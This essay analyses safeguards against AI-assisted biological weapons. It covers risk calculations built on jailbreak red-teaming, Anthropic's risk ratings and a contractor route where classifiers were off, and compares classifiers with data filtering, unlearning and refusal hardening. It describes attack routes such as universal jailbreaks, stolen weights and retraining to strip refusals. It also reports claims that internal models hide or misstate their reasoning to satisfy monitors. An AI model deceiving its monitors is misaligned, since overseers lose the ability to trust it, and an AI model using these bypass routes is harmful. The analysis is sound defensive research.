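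Enforcing bans would disrupt this test, because testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. The developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their recorded time. A separate red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. The adjustment matters because ten hours per ban may be right for someone who has to obtain each new identity from scratch but is far too many for someone who buys accounts in bulk.

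### Turning hours into risk

The developer next needs to know whether the added hours would make attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues calculate annual risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The integral averages p(t) over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. The uplift from the model is the risk with the safeguarded model available minus the risk without it.

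In the calculation, safeguards delay an attacker's progress. If an attacker with an unguarded model would get 60 requests answered in 800 hours of work, the same progress with a guarded model takes 800 hours plus the time needed to get 60 requests past the safeguards.

The inputs to this simplified example are all invented. Attackers make five attempts a year, and an attacker who completes the necessary work has a 2% chance of success. The work takes 2,000 hours without the model and 800 hours with an unguarded one. Testers need seven hours to get each answer, and the ban test adds three, so getting 60 answers adds 600 hours. Attackers persist for 400 hours on average, and the share who last at least h hours is e^(−h/400).

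| Situation | Hours needed | Share of attackers who persist | Successful attacks per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2,000 | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| Unguarded model | 800 | 13.5% | 13.5 |
| Model with safeguards | 1,400 | 3.0% | 3.0 |

Safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the model adds from 12.9 to 2.3 per 1,000 years, or by 82%. Whether that is enough depends on T. If each success cost $10 trillion, near the low end of the COVID-19 cost estimates cited in Anthropic's February Risk Report, the remaining uplift would cause about $23 billion in expected damage a year.

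Halving or doubling one input at a time shows how fragile the 2.3 is:

| Input | Extra attacks per 1,000 years if halved | Extra attacks per 1,000 years if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Average persistence (400 hours) | 0.09 | 9.2 |
| Work needed with an unguarded model (800 hours) | 7.5 | 0 |
| Time added by safeguards (600 hours) | 5.7 | 0 |
| Attempts per year (5) | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Work needed without the model (2,000 hours) | 0 | 3.0 |

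A zero means that using the safeguarded model would save an attacker no time. Persistence has the widest range, from 0.09 to 9.2. It is also one of the hardest inputs to measure, because very few people try to build these weapons and those who do try to stay hidden. Red-teaming measures only the time that safeguards add. So if attackers are twice as patient as a developer's experts guessed, the developer's risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of four even after an excellent red-team exercise.

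The average number of added hours can mislead too. Suppose one tester in ten finds a universal jailbreak after 100 hours and needs no further effort, while the other nine need the full 600. The average falls only to 550 hours, which implies 2.7 extra attacks per 1,000 years. Calculating the risk for each tester and then averaging gives 3.1. Clymer and colleagues keep the whole spread of results for this reason. A developer who publishes only an average hides the results of the fastest testers, who matter most.

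Their calculation also treats the model only as a way to save time. thezvi worries less about modest acceleration than about people doing things they otherwise could not do at all. A developer could represent such people with a p(t) that stays at zero without the model, however long they work. But the developer would then have to estimate how many novices are in that position, which is another question for experts because a red team can't answer it.

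### The month to respond

Safeguards can weaken after release, since far more people can then look for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working and promises to act within one month of learning that risk is approaching the threshold. It may repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then tested it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Risk rises gradually because most attackers are still in the middle of long projects. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

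The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, though, while the one month begins when the developer notices the problem. That leaves the developer about two months to notice it. Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap in its contractor traffic, so acting within a month of discovery would have been far too late.

The margin also depends on attackers needing a long time. In the invented example, someone who works 40 hours a week and starts on the day the jailbreak appears will have finished about a fifth of the 800 hours after a month. Someone with only 100 hours left will finish in two and a half weeks. For weapons that someone could build with only a few answers from the model, Clymer and colleagues don't think a developer could respond fast enough, and they leave the problem open. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, which is fair, but a critic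 can at least see which number to dispute.

### How Anthropic reached "very low"

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It used no such calculation, but made a separate argument for each of two groups of models.

For older models with lighter protections, Anthropic argued that even full access would not help an attacker much. Its evidence included a two-day trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, those with an unguarded Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4, which has ASL-3 protections, scored 63%, although every plan still had critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it was assessing, because it saves these expensive trials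 for models whose level of protection is in doubt. That is a sensible way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it is less helpful for estimating what would happen if the safeguards failed.

For the stronger models, Anthropic listed eight ways in which an attacker might get sustained help and considered how likely each one was. It redacted one of them. The other seven were:

| Way of getting help | Anthropic's main reason for thinking it unlikely |
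|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | It knew of none since May 2025 |
| Find a universal jailbreak alone | Extensive red-teaming had found few, and most seemed to make the answers worse |
| Buy one | The sellers would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buyers would risk detection |
| Misuse an exempted account | It vets and monitors these customers and watches for leaked access keys |
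| Steal the weights | Most attackers would find this very hard |
| Use a stolen copy that someone else has released | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would probably notice the copy and act |
| Ask harmless-looking questions | It designed the classifiers to limit this tactic |

This assessment adds up the risk from each route in words rather than numbers. It is strongest on public jailbreaks, because Anthropic had more than 100 active bounty hunters a month and paid outside firms to search for jailbreaks online. It is weaker than it looks on exempted accounts. One life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 people, a few hundred other users had exemptions, and Anthropic set no limit for government users with security clearances on classified networks. Anthropic also expected to grant more exemptions over time.

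Two other disclosures weaken the argument. Anthropic had fixed all but the latest of the jailbreaks it found privately, but the fixes had taken longer than it hoped. It had also "de-emphasized" log review because the results were not actionable enough. Anthropic had listed log review among its safeguards in May 2025, so a reader relying on that list would have counted a layer the company no longer prioritized. The bio-misuse cases it published in September suggest that de-emphasizing log review was a mistake, since investigators found a covert service by following up a single block.

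### Why the August report revised it to "low"

None of the seven published entries covers someone who works for a data vendor. Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" after it found the gap in its contractor traffic, The Next Web reports. The earlier rating had not accounted for this route. Nobody had found a new jailbreak or evidence of an actual attack.

A footnote in the February report makes the omission look worse. In it, Anthropic wrote that a period in which its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests would be somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available. Anthropic expected such events to be rare, but one had already been going on for nine months on the contractor platforms.

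Anthropic did run regular checks for this kind of failure. It sent identical test prompts to its own service and to the versions hosted by Amazon and Google, and confirmed that all three blocked the same content. The checks could find discrepancies only among the platforms Anthropic tested.

A safety case in the style of Clymer and colleagues might not have caught the problem, because its developer could have forgotten the same platforms. But it would have included the claim that the tested safeguards were no stronger than those in actual use. A reviewer with access to the company's systems could have checked that claim across all traffic, which would have exposed the gap. Anthropic's argument contained no claim that would have led a reviewer to the gap as directly.

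Outside reviewers had little role in either verdict on weapons. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports, but did not request one for the August report.

It is also hard to know how much worse "low" is than "very low". thezvi complains that nobody has strictly defined these ratings, and accepts "low" for biological weapons for now, largely because very few people want to carry out such attacks. That judgment is reasonable, but it attributes little of the low risk to the safeguards.

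Anthropic does give numbers for a related danger, the development of novel weapons by well-resourced groups. According to thezvi, it gives each such group a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop one, a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade of the weapon then being used or escaping. With ten groups, an assumption that thezvi doesn't attribute to Anthropic, multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 20,000 per decade and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 50. These match the lowest and highest estimates that thezvi says the company discusses, and they differ by a factor of 400. thezvi thinks even the high end is too low. With a range that wide, the choice of inputs affects whether the layers are judged to be enough much more than halving a classifier's miss rate does.

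### What people can obtain and what the model knows

Anthropic's verdicts and the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues both rest on the view that risk depends on what people can actually obtain from a model. Tested behavioral layers can therefore be enough even if the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. The developer in the safety case can't argue that the model lacks the ability to help, so it argues that safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a less capable model without them. Anthropic concluded in February that its protections met the standard it recommends to the whole industry.

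There are good reasons for this view. People already keep some dangerous things behind barriers instead of destroying them, such as pathogens in research laboratories. Biology that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines. And an AI developer can strengthen a classifier in days.

The opposing view is that a single failure could expose dangerous knowledge left in the model, so layered behavioral safeguards deserve less credit than their test results suggest. thezvi comes close to this view but does not call for removing the knowledge. thezvi distrusts Anthropic's faith in its classifiers and its focus on universal jailbreaks, and expects other mistakes like the contractor gap. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained help is probably more useful, but thinks a single exchange could still make a large difference to someone stuck at only one or two points.

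Brent and McKelvey (2025) also doubt that work on the model's behavior will be enough. Their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argues that models can already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. They think better tests could help developers train safer models, but that avoiding a catastrophe may still take "broader interventions". The phrase could refer equally to controls on laboratories and materials or to changes in what models know.

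According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that models with publicly released weights are harder to keep safe because developers can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. The same is true of stolen weights, which is one of the best arguments for discounting the protection that safeguards give. The developer therefore has to keep control of the weights for as long as the knowledge in them is dangerous.

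The two sides disagree less about the structure of the problem than about one number. Let q be the share of attackers who reach the model by a route where the safeguards don't work, whether through theft, a forgotten platform or a shared failure. Then

total uplift = (1 − q) × uplift with safeguards + q × uplift without them

In the invented example, the uplift is 2.3 extra attacks per 1,000 years when the safeguards work and 12.9 when they fail. If q is 10%, the total is 3.4. Making the safeguards perfect wherever they work would lower the total only to 1.3. Lowering it further requires a smaller q or a model that helps less when its safeguards fail. Removing the dangerous knowledge is meant to achieve the second.

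This suggests that the size of the discount should depend on the model. A flat penalty for every model that retains dangerous knowledge would be arbitrary, since the term q × uplift without safeguards is tiny for a weak model and may dominate the total for a strong one. That term also grows with each generation of models even if the safeguards stay equally good. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 states that the unsafeguarded model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although the company doesn't think the model crosses its threshold for novel weapons. A safety case about novices doesn't cover those actors, who are also the ones most able to steal weights.

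I think the opposing side has the stronger argument about q, because the only published check of this kind found an open route that had lasted most of a year. But that doesn't show that behavioral layers can never be enough. A model like Sonnet 4 adds little even without safeguards, so q could be quite large without much effect on the total.

### When a similar model is freely available

A developer can also argue that its safeguards matter little if attackers can download a comparable model from someone else. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what already exists. Suppose a free model with no working safeguards reduces the work in the invented example from 2,000 hours to 1,200. The work still takes 1,400 hours with the guarded model, so no sensible attacker would use it, and its marginal risk is zero.

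The total risk has nevertheless risen from 0.7 to 5.0 attacks per 1,000 years. If several developers each measure their own contribution against everyone else's models, each may truthfully report that it adds almost nothing, and nobody will be responsible for the increase. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. In its Risk Reports, it estimates both the marginal risk and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In February it gave both the same rating.

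Even in the marginal sense, the argument doesn't justify removing safeguards. In the example, the work would still take only 800 hours with an unguarded frontier model, much less than with the free one, and the total would rise from 5.0 to 13.5. The argument works only when the free model is about as helpful as the unguarded frontier model. By Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5 doesn't meet that condition, because it could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

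The policy conclusion is also disputed. Amodei's concern about open weights supports closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which would also benefit companies that keep their weights private. Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture, and that supporters of open models think the models' main strength is that no single company controls them. The commercial interest is real, but it doesn't affect whether a developer can recall a model after releasing its weights.

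### The cost of blocking too much

Safeguards that block nearly everything in a subject would pass most of these tests, and Fable 5's biology safeguards came close to blocking that much at launch. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company developed a more precise classifier. Launching with the broad safeguards made Fable 5 available sooner for other work, but people who wanted it for biology couldn't use it for most of what they needed.

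In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, cremieux criticized the restrictions, calling the company's approach "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". cremieux also argued that Anthropic made strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology, and that this could lead to heavy-handed regulation. The complaint about evidence is partly fair, since Anthropic redacts much of what would support its claims. But its trials did find that models without safeguards help people plan attacks, so its concern has some basis.

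In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training examples, adding detailed descriptions of harmless uses. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier. The change cut biology blocks by about 85% and lets users get help with laboratory results, symptoms, coursework and more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

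The remaining false refusals therefore fall mostly on the people who could do the most good with the model. They are hard to avoid because these people's requests look like an attacker's. For example, researchers grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has a verification program that gives accepted life scientists more permissive safeguards. This reduces false refusals for them, but the safety of their traffic then depends on vetting.

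Whether the August change was a good trade depends on how long the new classifier withstands a red team, and Anthropic hasn't published that figure. If the looser classifier lets through only harmless requests, the change has almost no downside. If it also makes jailbreaks easier, even a small drop in the time safeguards add matters. In the invented example, reducing that time from 600 hours to 500 raises the uplift from 2.3 to 3.2 extra attacks per 1,000 years, an increase of more than a third.

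The benefit of sending requests to a weaker model also depends on how weak that model is. Opus 5, now the fallback for Fable 5, drafted a complete research plan on pox viruses in about an hour. A fallback spares users a flat refusal, but each new fallback model needs its own assessment.

### Doubts about the strongest internal models

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at both companies no longer think the newest models can be released safely at all. Some insiders believe the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

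The worry is mostly that the companies can't control the models, not that customers will use them to build weapons. But it also matters for misuse, because a test of safeguards is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues explicitly claimed in their safety case that it does, arguing partly that models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to satisfy monitors. A developer writing the same safety case today would need new evidence that its model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

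Keeping a model internal closes the public interface, where most of the tested layers are, but employees, contractors and thieves can still reach the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. The accounts come from unnamed sources and don't show that any particular safeguard against weapons has failed, but they suggest that staff with access to the strongest models have less confidence in the layers than the published ratings imply.

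### When behavioral layers can compensate

Behavioral layers can make up for dangerous knowledge left in a model if all of the following conditions hold. Each condition needs separate evidence, and Anthropic's disclosures show roughly how far the most open developer has got in providing it.

| Condition | Evidence that would show it | What Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards run on every route to the model | A full inventory of traffic, with test requests sent through each route, including contractors and staff | Its regular checks covered three platforms and missed the contractors |
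| A few answers don't help much | Trials that compare novices who get one session with an unguarded model to novices who get months | It expects sustained help to matter more but has no confident view |
| Getting enough answers takes longer than attackers will persist | Red-team curves for the assembled system, a separate test of bans, and a defended estimate of persistence | Many hours of red-teaming, but no estimate of persistence |
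| The developer finds and repairs failures before an attacker can finish | Records of the time from a failure's start to its discovery and repair, including unannounced drills | Repairs were slower than it hoped, and one gap lasted eleven months |
| The weights stay secure while their knowledge is dangerous | Independent attacks on the company's security by teams as capable as the likely thieves | Protection against most attackers, but not against the most capable states |
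| Useful work remains possible at the tested settings | False refusals on harmless biology, measured with the same classifier that the red team attacked | About 85% fewer biology blocks, with no matching red-team figure |
| The conclusion survives pessimistic inputs | A numerical threshold, ranges for every input, and an outside review of the result | Ratings in words for known weapons, without a numerical threshold |

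A strong result in one row can't always make up for a weak one in another. Faster repairs can compensate for a classifier that attackers beat more often, because both affect how long someone has access. But no classifier can compensate for stolen weights or an unguarded platform, and no repair is fast enough if an attacker needs only one answer. In any of these cases, if the model would give substantial help without its safeguards, the developer has to restrict who can reach it, withhold it, or make sure it no longer has the knowledge.

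## What removing or locking the knowledge adds to the count

Another behavioral layer doesn't change q, the share of attackers who reach the model by a route where the safeguards don't work. A change to the weights can reduce uplift for those attackers too, because every copy of the model includes it. Whether a developer should work next on the weights or on another behavioral layer therefore depends on q and on how well the weight change withstands attempts to reverse it.

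Developers have three main options. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, use unlearning to remove the knowledge from a finished model, or leave the knowledge in place and lock it behind refusals that are harder to strip out.

### Filtering the training data

A filter scores every document before training and drops the ones that look dangerous. The developer then trains the model from scratch on what is left.

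In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text with dual-use biology filtered out. Their stricter filter dropped about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A less strict one, which sent suspicious documents to a small classifier to be checked again, used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone.

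When the models had to answer without seeing the options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their abilities outside biology. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text on the filtered subjects. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier defenses had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

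O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is small in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to retrain a model briefly can do it for longer at little extra cost. They expect the bottleneck to be good training material. The harmless substitute they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and a dangerous equivalent might require rarer expertise. They also say nobody yet knows how the effort of assembling such material relates to how well it works.

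When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as readily as ordinary ones. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together. Teaching the filtered models false biology brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless tests. But the unfiltered model was less than nine points better than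 guessing. It had little knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence about a model that knows a great deal. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring the knowledge back.

They also found that a filter that does well in testing can fail on real training data. One classifier was their most accurate on artificial test documents, but when they used it as a second check on what the chosen filter flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

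### How long filtering lasts

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and biology as the neighboring subject to preserve. Their filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the difference was about 30 times. Both differences grew with model size, so filtering may work even better on larger models.

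The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in training, not how much effort a thief would need to teach it medicine afterwards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that effort for models of up to about a billion weights. They counted how many tokens of medical research text a filtered model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. They also tested their own method, which filters documents and then, at regular intervals during training, pushes the model away from some of the removed material.

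| Treatment of the largest model | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression during training is the most promising method in the table, and its advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen books' worth of text, which would hardly delay someone who stole the model and had the right books.

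Document filtering resisted 300 million tokens of retraining in one study and gave way after 100,000 in the other, most likely because the studies tested different things. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can recall specific facts, which is what O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their models were also about seven times larger and trained on far more text. For weapons, recall of facts is closer to what matters, but neither test measures whether a person with the retrained model could get any further in a laboratory.

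Some developers already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering has been the preferred safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's left out many viral proteins. The same paper notes that nobody had tested how well filtering resists retraining in such models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material when it trained its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. An outsider can't give a company's filter a value without knowing what the company removed and how it checked the result.

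### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is attractive because it works on an existing model and so avoids a new training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But most methods hide knowledge more than they erase it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with RMU, a widely used method that steers the model's internal activity on dangerous topics toward noise. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability, and the experimenters concluded that existing unlearning methods were not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) cites work in which suppressed knowledge came back without an attack, after harmless retraining or after someone compressed the model to make it cheaper to run.

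Filtering does better on the same kind of test. In models with 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times fewer tokens to undo RMU than to undo their best token filter, but only 1.5 times fewer than to undo document filtering. The RMU model scored worse than the filtered models before retraining, so a test without retraining would have wrongly ranked RMU above filtering.

The newest paper, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), gets a better result and offers an explanation for why unlearning has been so shallow. When a model reads dangerous biology, most of the variation in its internal activity reflects general things such as common words and the broad idea of a virus. Standard unlearning methods mostly edit those general patterns. This damages harmless abilities, and the unlearning is easy to reverse because retraining on related text repairs the same patterns. The RepSelect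 method suppresses the general patterns before each edit. In one model, about 6% of the change it made fell among the 50 most prominent patterns, compared with 33% to 41% for standard methods and 34% for a retraining attack.

The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of content, and allowed every method the same small amount of damage to ordinary text. After retraining, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods had. For hazardous biology in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, that probability was 1.7% after unlearning and rose to at most 3.3% during the retraining attack. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better than one who didn't.

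These are the best published figures for unlearning, but the ratio of 40 makes the method look better than it is. Within the permitted damage, some of the older methods had barely changed the model's biology answers, so almost any real effect would be many times larger. The retraining attack was also small. For biology it used 282 short texts, repeated ten times, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens. Nobody has yet tested RepSelect and a filtered model against the same attack, so RepSelect is good evidence that unlearning doesn't have to be shallow, but much weaker evidence that it would delay someone who stole the model and had plenty of relevant text to retrain it on.

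### Refusals that are harder to strip out

Two 2026 methods try to make refusal depend on more than the single feature that Arditi and colleagues removed.

To fix fail-open refusal, Coalson and Hong find a feature the model relies on to refuse, switch it off, and train the model to refuse without it. They do this ten times, keeping the earlier features switched off. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defenses. The models also answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% under the other defenses. The difference in attack success between this method and the best rival, latent adversarial training, was not statistically significant, so the gain is mainly fewer false refusals.

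The 1.6% figure excludes some harder tests. When an attacker could make thousands of random variations of each request, 14% of harmful requests eventually succeeded against one hardened model and 12% against another. Without the training, the rates were 98% and 82%. Three of the five hardened models resisted a different type of attack well, but it succeeded against Llama 3 more than 83% of the time. That attack requires more control than a chat user normally has. Coalson and Hong didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering, as most frontier models now are, and they warn that refusal may work differently in those models.

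*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with someone who holds the weights. Tools that strip out refusal find the direction along which the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then delete it. INSEP trains the model so that the two kinds of activity overlap along that direction, which leaves the tools little to delete. The model still refuses by other means.

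The researchers compared seven defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion weights. Their score combines harmlessness under attack with coherent and direct answers, few false refusals, and general knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.799, the next best defense 0.563, and models with no added defense 0.469. A combined score was necessary because a broken model can look safe. For example, another defense cut the smallest Llama model's harm score to almost zero by making it refuse everything.

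INSEP's main limit appears in a small test in the appendix. The researchers retrained that Llama model on harmful examples for 100 steps, a very modest amount:

| Version of the model | Harm after the worst refusal-stripping attack | Harm after brief harmful retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 |

All seven defenses ended within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four were worse than it. Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main comparison because it didn't separate the defenses. That is a fair reason when comparing defenses, but the result is a serious warning for anyone relying on one. They also did not test an attacker who runs a new search on the defended model for a better way to remove its refusals.

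Hardened refusal therefore belongs among the safeguards as a better version of refusal training. It helps wherever people can only send the model prompts, including on routes where a fault has switched off the classifiers, and it stops some people who download a ready-made tool. If someone who can retrain the model steals it, hardened refusal should add almost no protection, because the model still contains all the knowledge.

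### Failures with different causes

Removing dangerous knowledge would probably share fewer failures with the existing layers than another classifier would. Behavioral layers fail when they miss a harmful request or aren't running. A filtered model fails when the filter missed some documents, the model infers what it wasn't taught, or someone supplies the information later. Rewording a question doesn't help if the model has no answer to give, and a setting like the flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for its contractors can't restore documents that were never in the training data.

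A training-data filter and a real-time classifier can miss the same material. Chen and colleagues chose a constitutional classifier as their filter, the same kind of system that Anthropic uses to screen conversations. If a developer wrote one constitution for both jobs and it omitted a route to a weapon, the filter would leave that material in the training data and the real-time classifier would let through questions about it. Writing the two definitions of what is dangerous separately, and comparing what each one misses, would reduce this risk.

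Removal is also the only one of these measures with a chance of still working after a theft. How much credit it deserves depends on the method and the route:

| Method | A route where people can only type | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Works unless the user supplies the information | Works until the thief retrains the model on good enough material |
| Older unlearning methods | Reduces what the model can tell people | Almost none, since brief retraining restores most of the knowledge |
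| RepSelect | Reduces what the model can tell people | Promising against small retraining attacks, untested against large ones |
| Hardened refusal | Makes refusals more reliable | Works against some ready-made tools but not against retraining |

Rathi and Radford found that their token filter made refusal training more effective, even though one might expect a filtered model to be worse at refusing because it can't recognize what it never learned. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model seems to have learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for separating a dangerous part of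 it from the rest. A developer who wants both layers should test them together.

### Lost science and missing proof

Filtering does the most damage in the subjects where AI could do the most good. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology. The token filter slightly lowered biology scores, and suppression during training hurt biology somewhat more than document filtering did. These losses are also harder to fix than a false refusal. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology classifier in August, two months after launch, but a developer who filtered too much has to wait for the next training run or teach the model the missing material.

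O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that uses filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. A company could keep dual-use material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A thief who took the weights would not automatically get the database, and the company could disconnect it at any time. Vetting would still matter, since an approved user would have both the model and the material.

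The same weakness limits filtering when a capable model has a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information by searching, so can a person, which leaves little uplift. That is a good answer for facts that are easy to look up and understand. It is less convincing when a novice could find the right papers but couldn't interpret them, combine them or work out why an experiment had failed, because a filtered model might still help with all of that.

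A strong model may also reason its way to the knowledge the filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi point out that even after careful filtering, a model can still learn the unwanted subject from the remaining text. Anthropic's models showed skill on gene-therapy viruses without explicit training, which suggests how far this could go. If that skill came from general biology and general reasoning, a filter narrow enough to spare useful science would probably not have removed it. All the filtering studies used models that were far weaker than today's and less able to fill in gaps, so their results may overstate what filtering would do for a frontier model.

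It is also very hard to prove that knowledge is gone. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) explains that different wording, added context or a conversation of several turns can bring out the same piece of knowledge, so a model that fails one set of questions may answer another correctly. Retraining attacks are a stricter test, but O'Brien and colleagues note that even these give only a lower bound on what the worst attack could recover. A developer should state what its testers tried, with how much material and for how long, much as it would report the hours that a red team spent on a classifier. Others can then check a claim such as "The model resisted 300 million tokens of retraining" and try to beat it.

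### A further classifier or a removal step

The invented attackers from the earlier risk calculation can show when removal is the better choice. The model adds 2.3 successful attacks per 1,000 years where the safeguards work and 12.9 where they don't. Suppose the developer can fund only one project, either another classifier or a removal step. The classifier is generously assumed to prevent 90% of the remaining uplift wherever the safeguards run. The removal step would halve uplift on every route.

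The table gives total extra attacks per 1,000 years. In the last column, every unguarded attacker is a thief who can undo the removal completely.

| Share of attackers who avoid the safeguards (q) | Neither project | Further classifier | Removal that lasts | Removal that thieves undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

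When q is 1%, the classifier is clearly better because nearly everyone encounters it. When q is 25%, lasting removal is better, since the classifier leaves 3.4 extra attacks, almost all by people who never encountered it. The two projects are equal when q is about 12.5%.

The break-even point follows from what each project prevents. Let G be the uplift with safeguards and U the uplift without them. Let c be the share of G that the classifier prevents, and r the share of uplift that removal prevents on every route. The classifier prevents c(1 − q)G and removal prevents r[(1 − q)G + qU], so removal is better when

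q ÷ (1 − q) > G(c − r) ÷ (rU).

The break-even point depends heavily on the classifier preventing 90% of the remaining uplift. In the earlier example of two layers with a correlation of 0.4, the second caught only 54% of what the first missed. If the classifier likewise prevented only 54% of the remaining uplift, the break-even point would drop from 12.5% to 1.4%. If it prevented half or less, lasting removal would be at least as good whatever the value of q.

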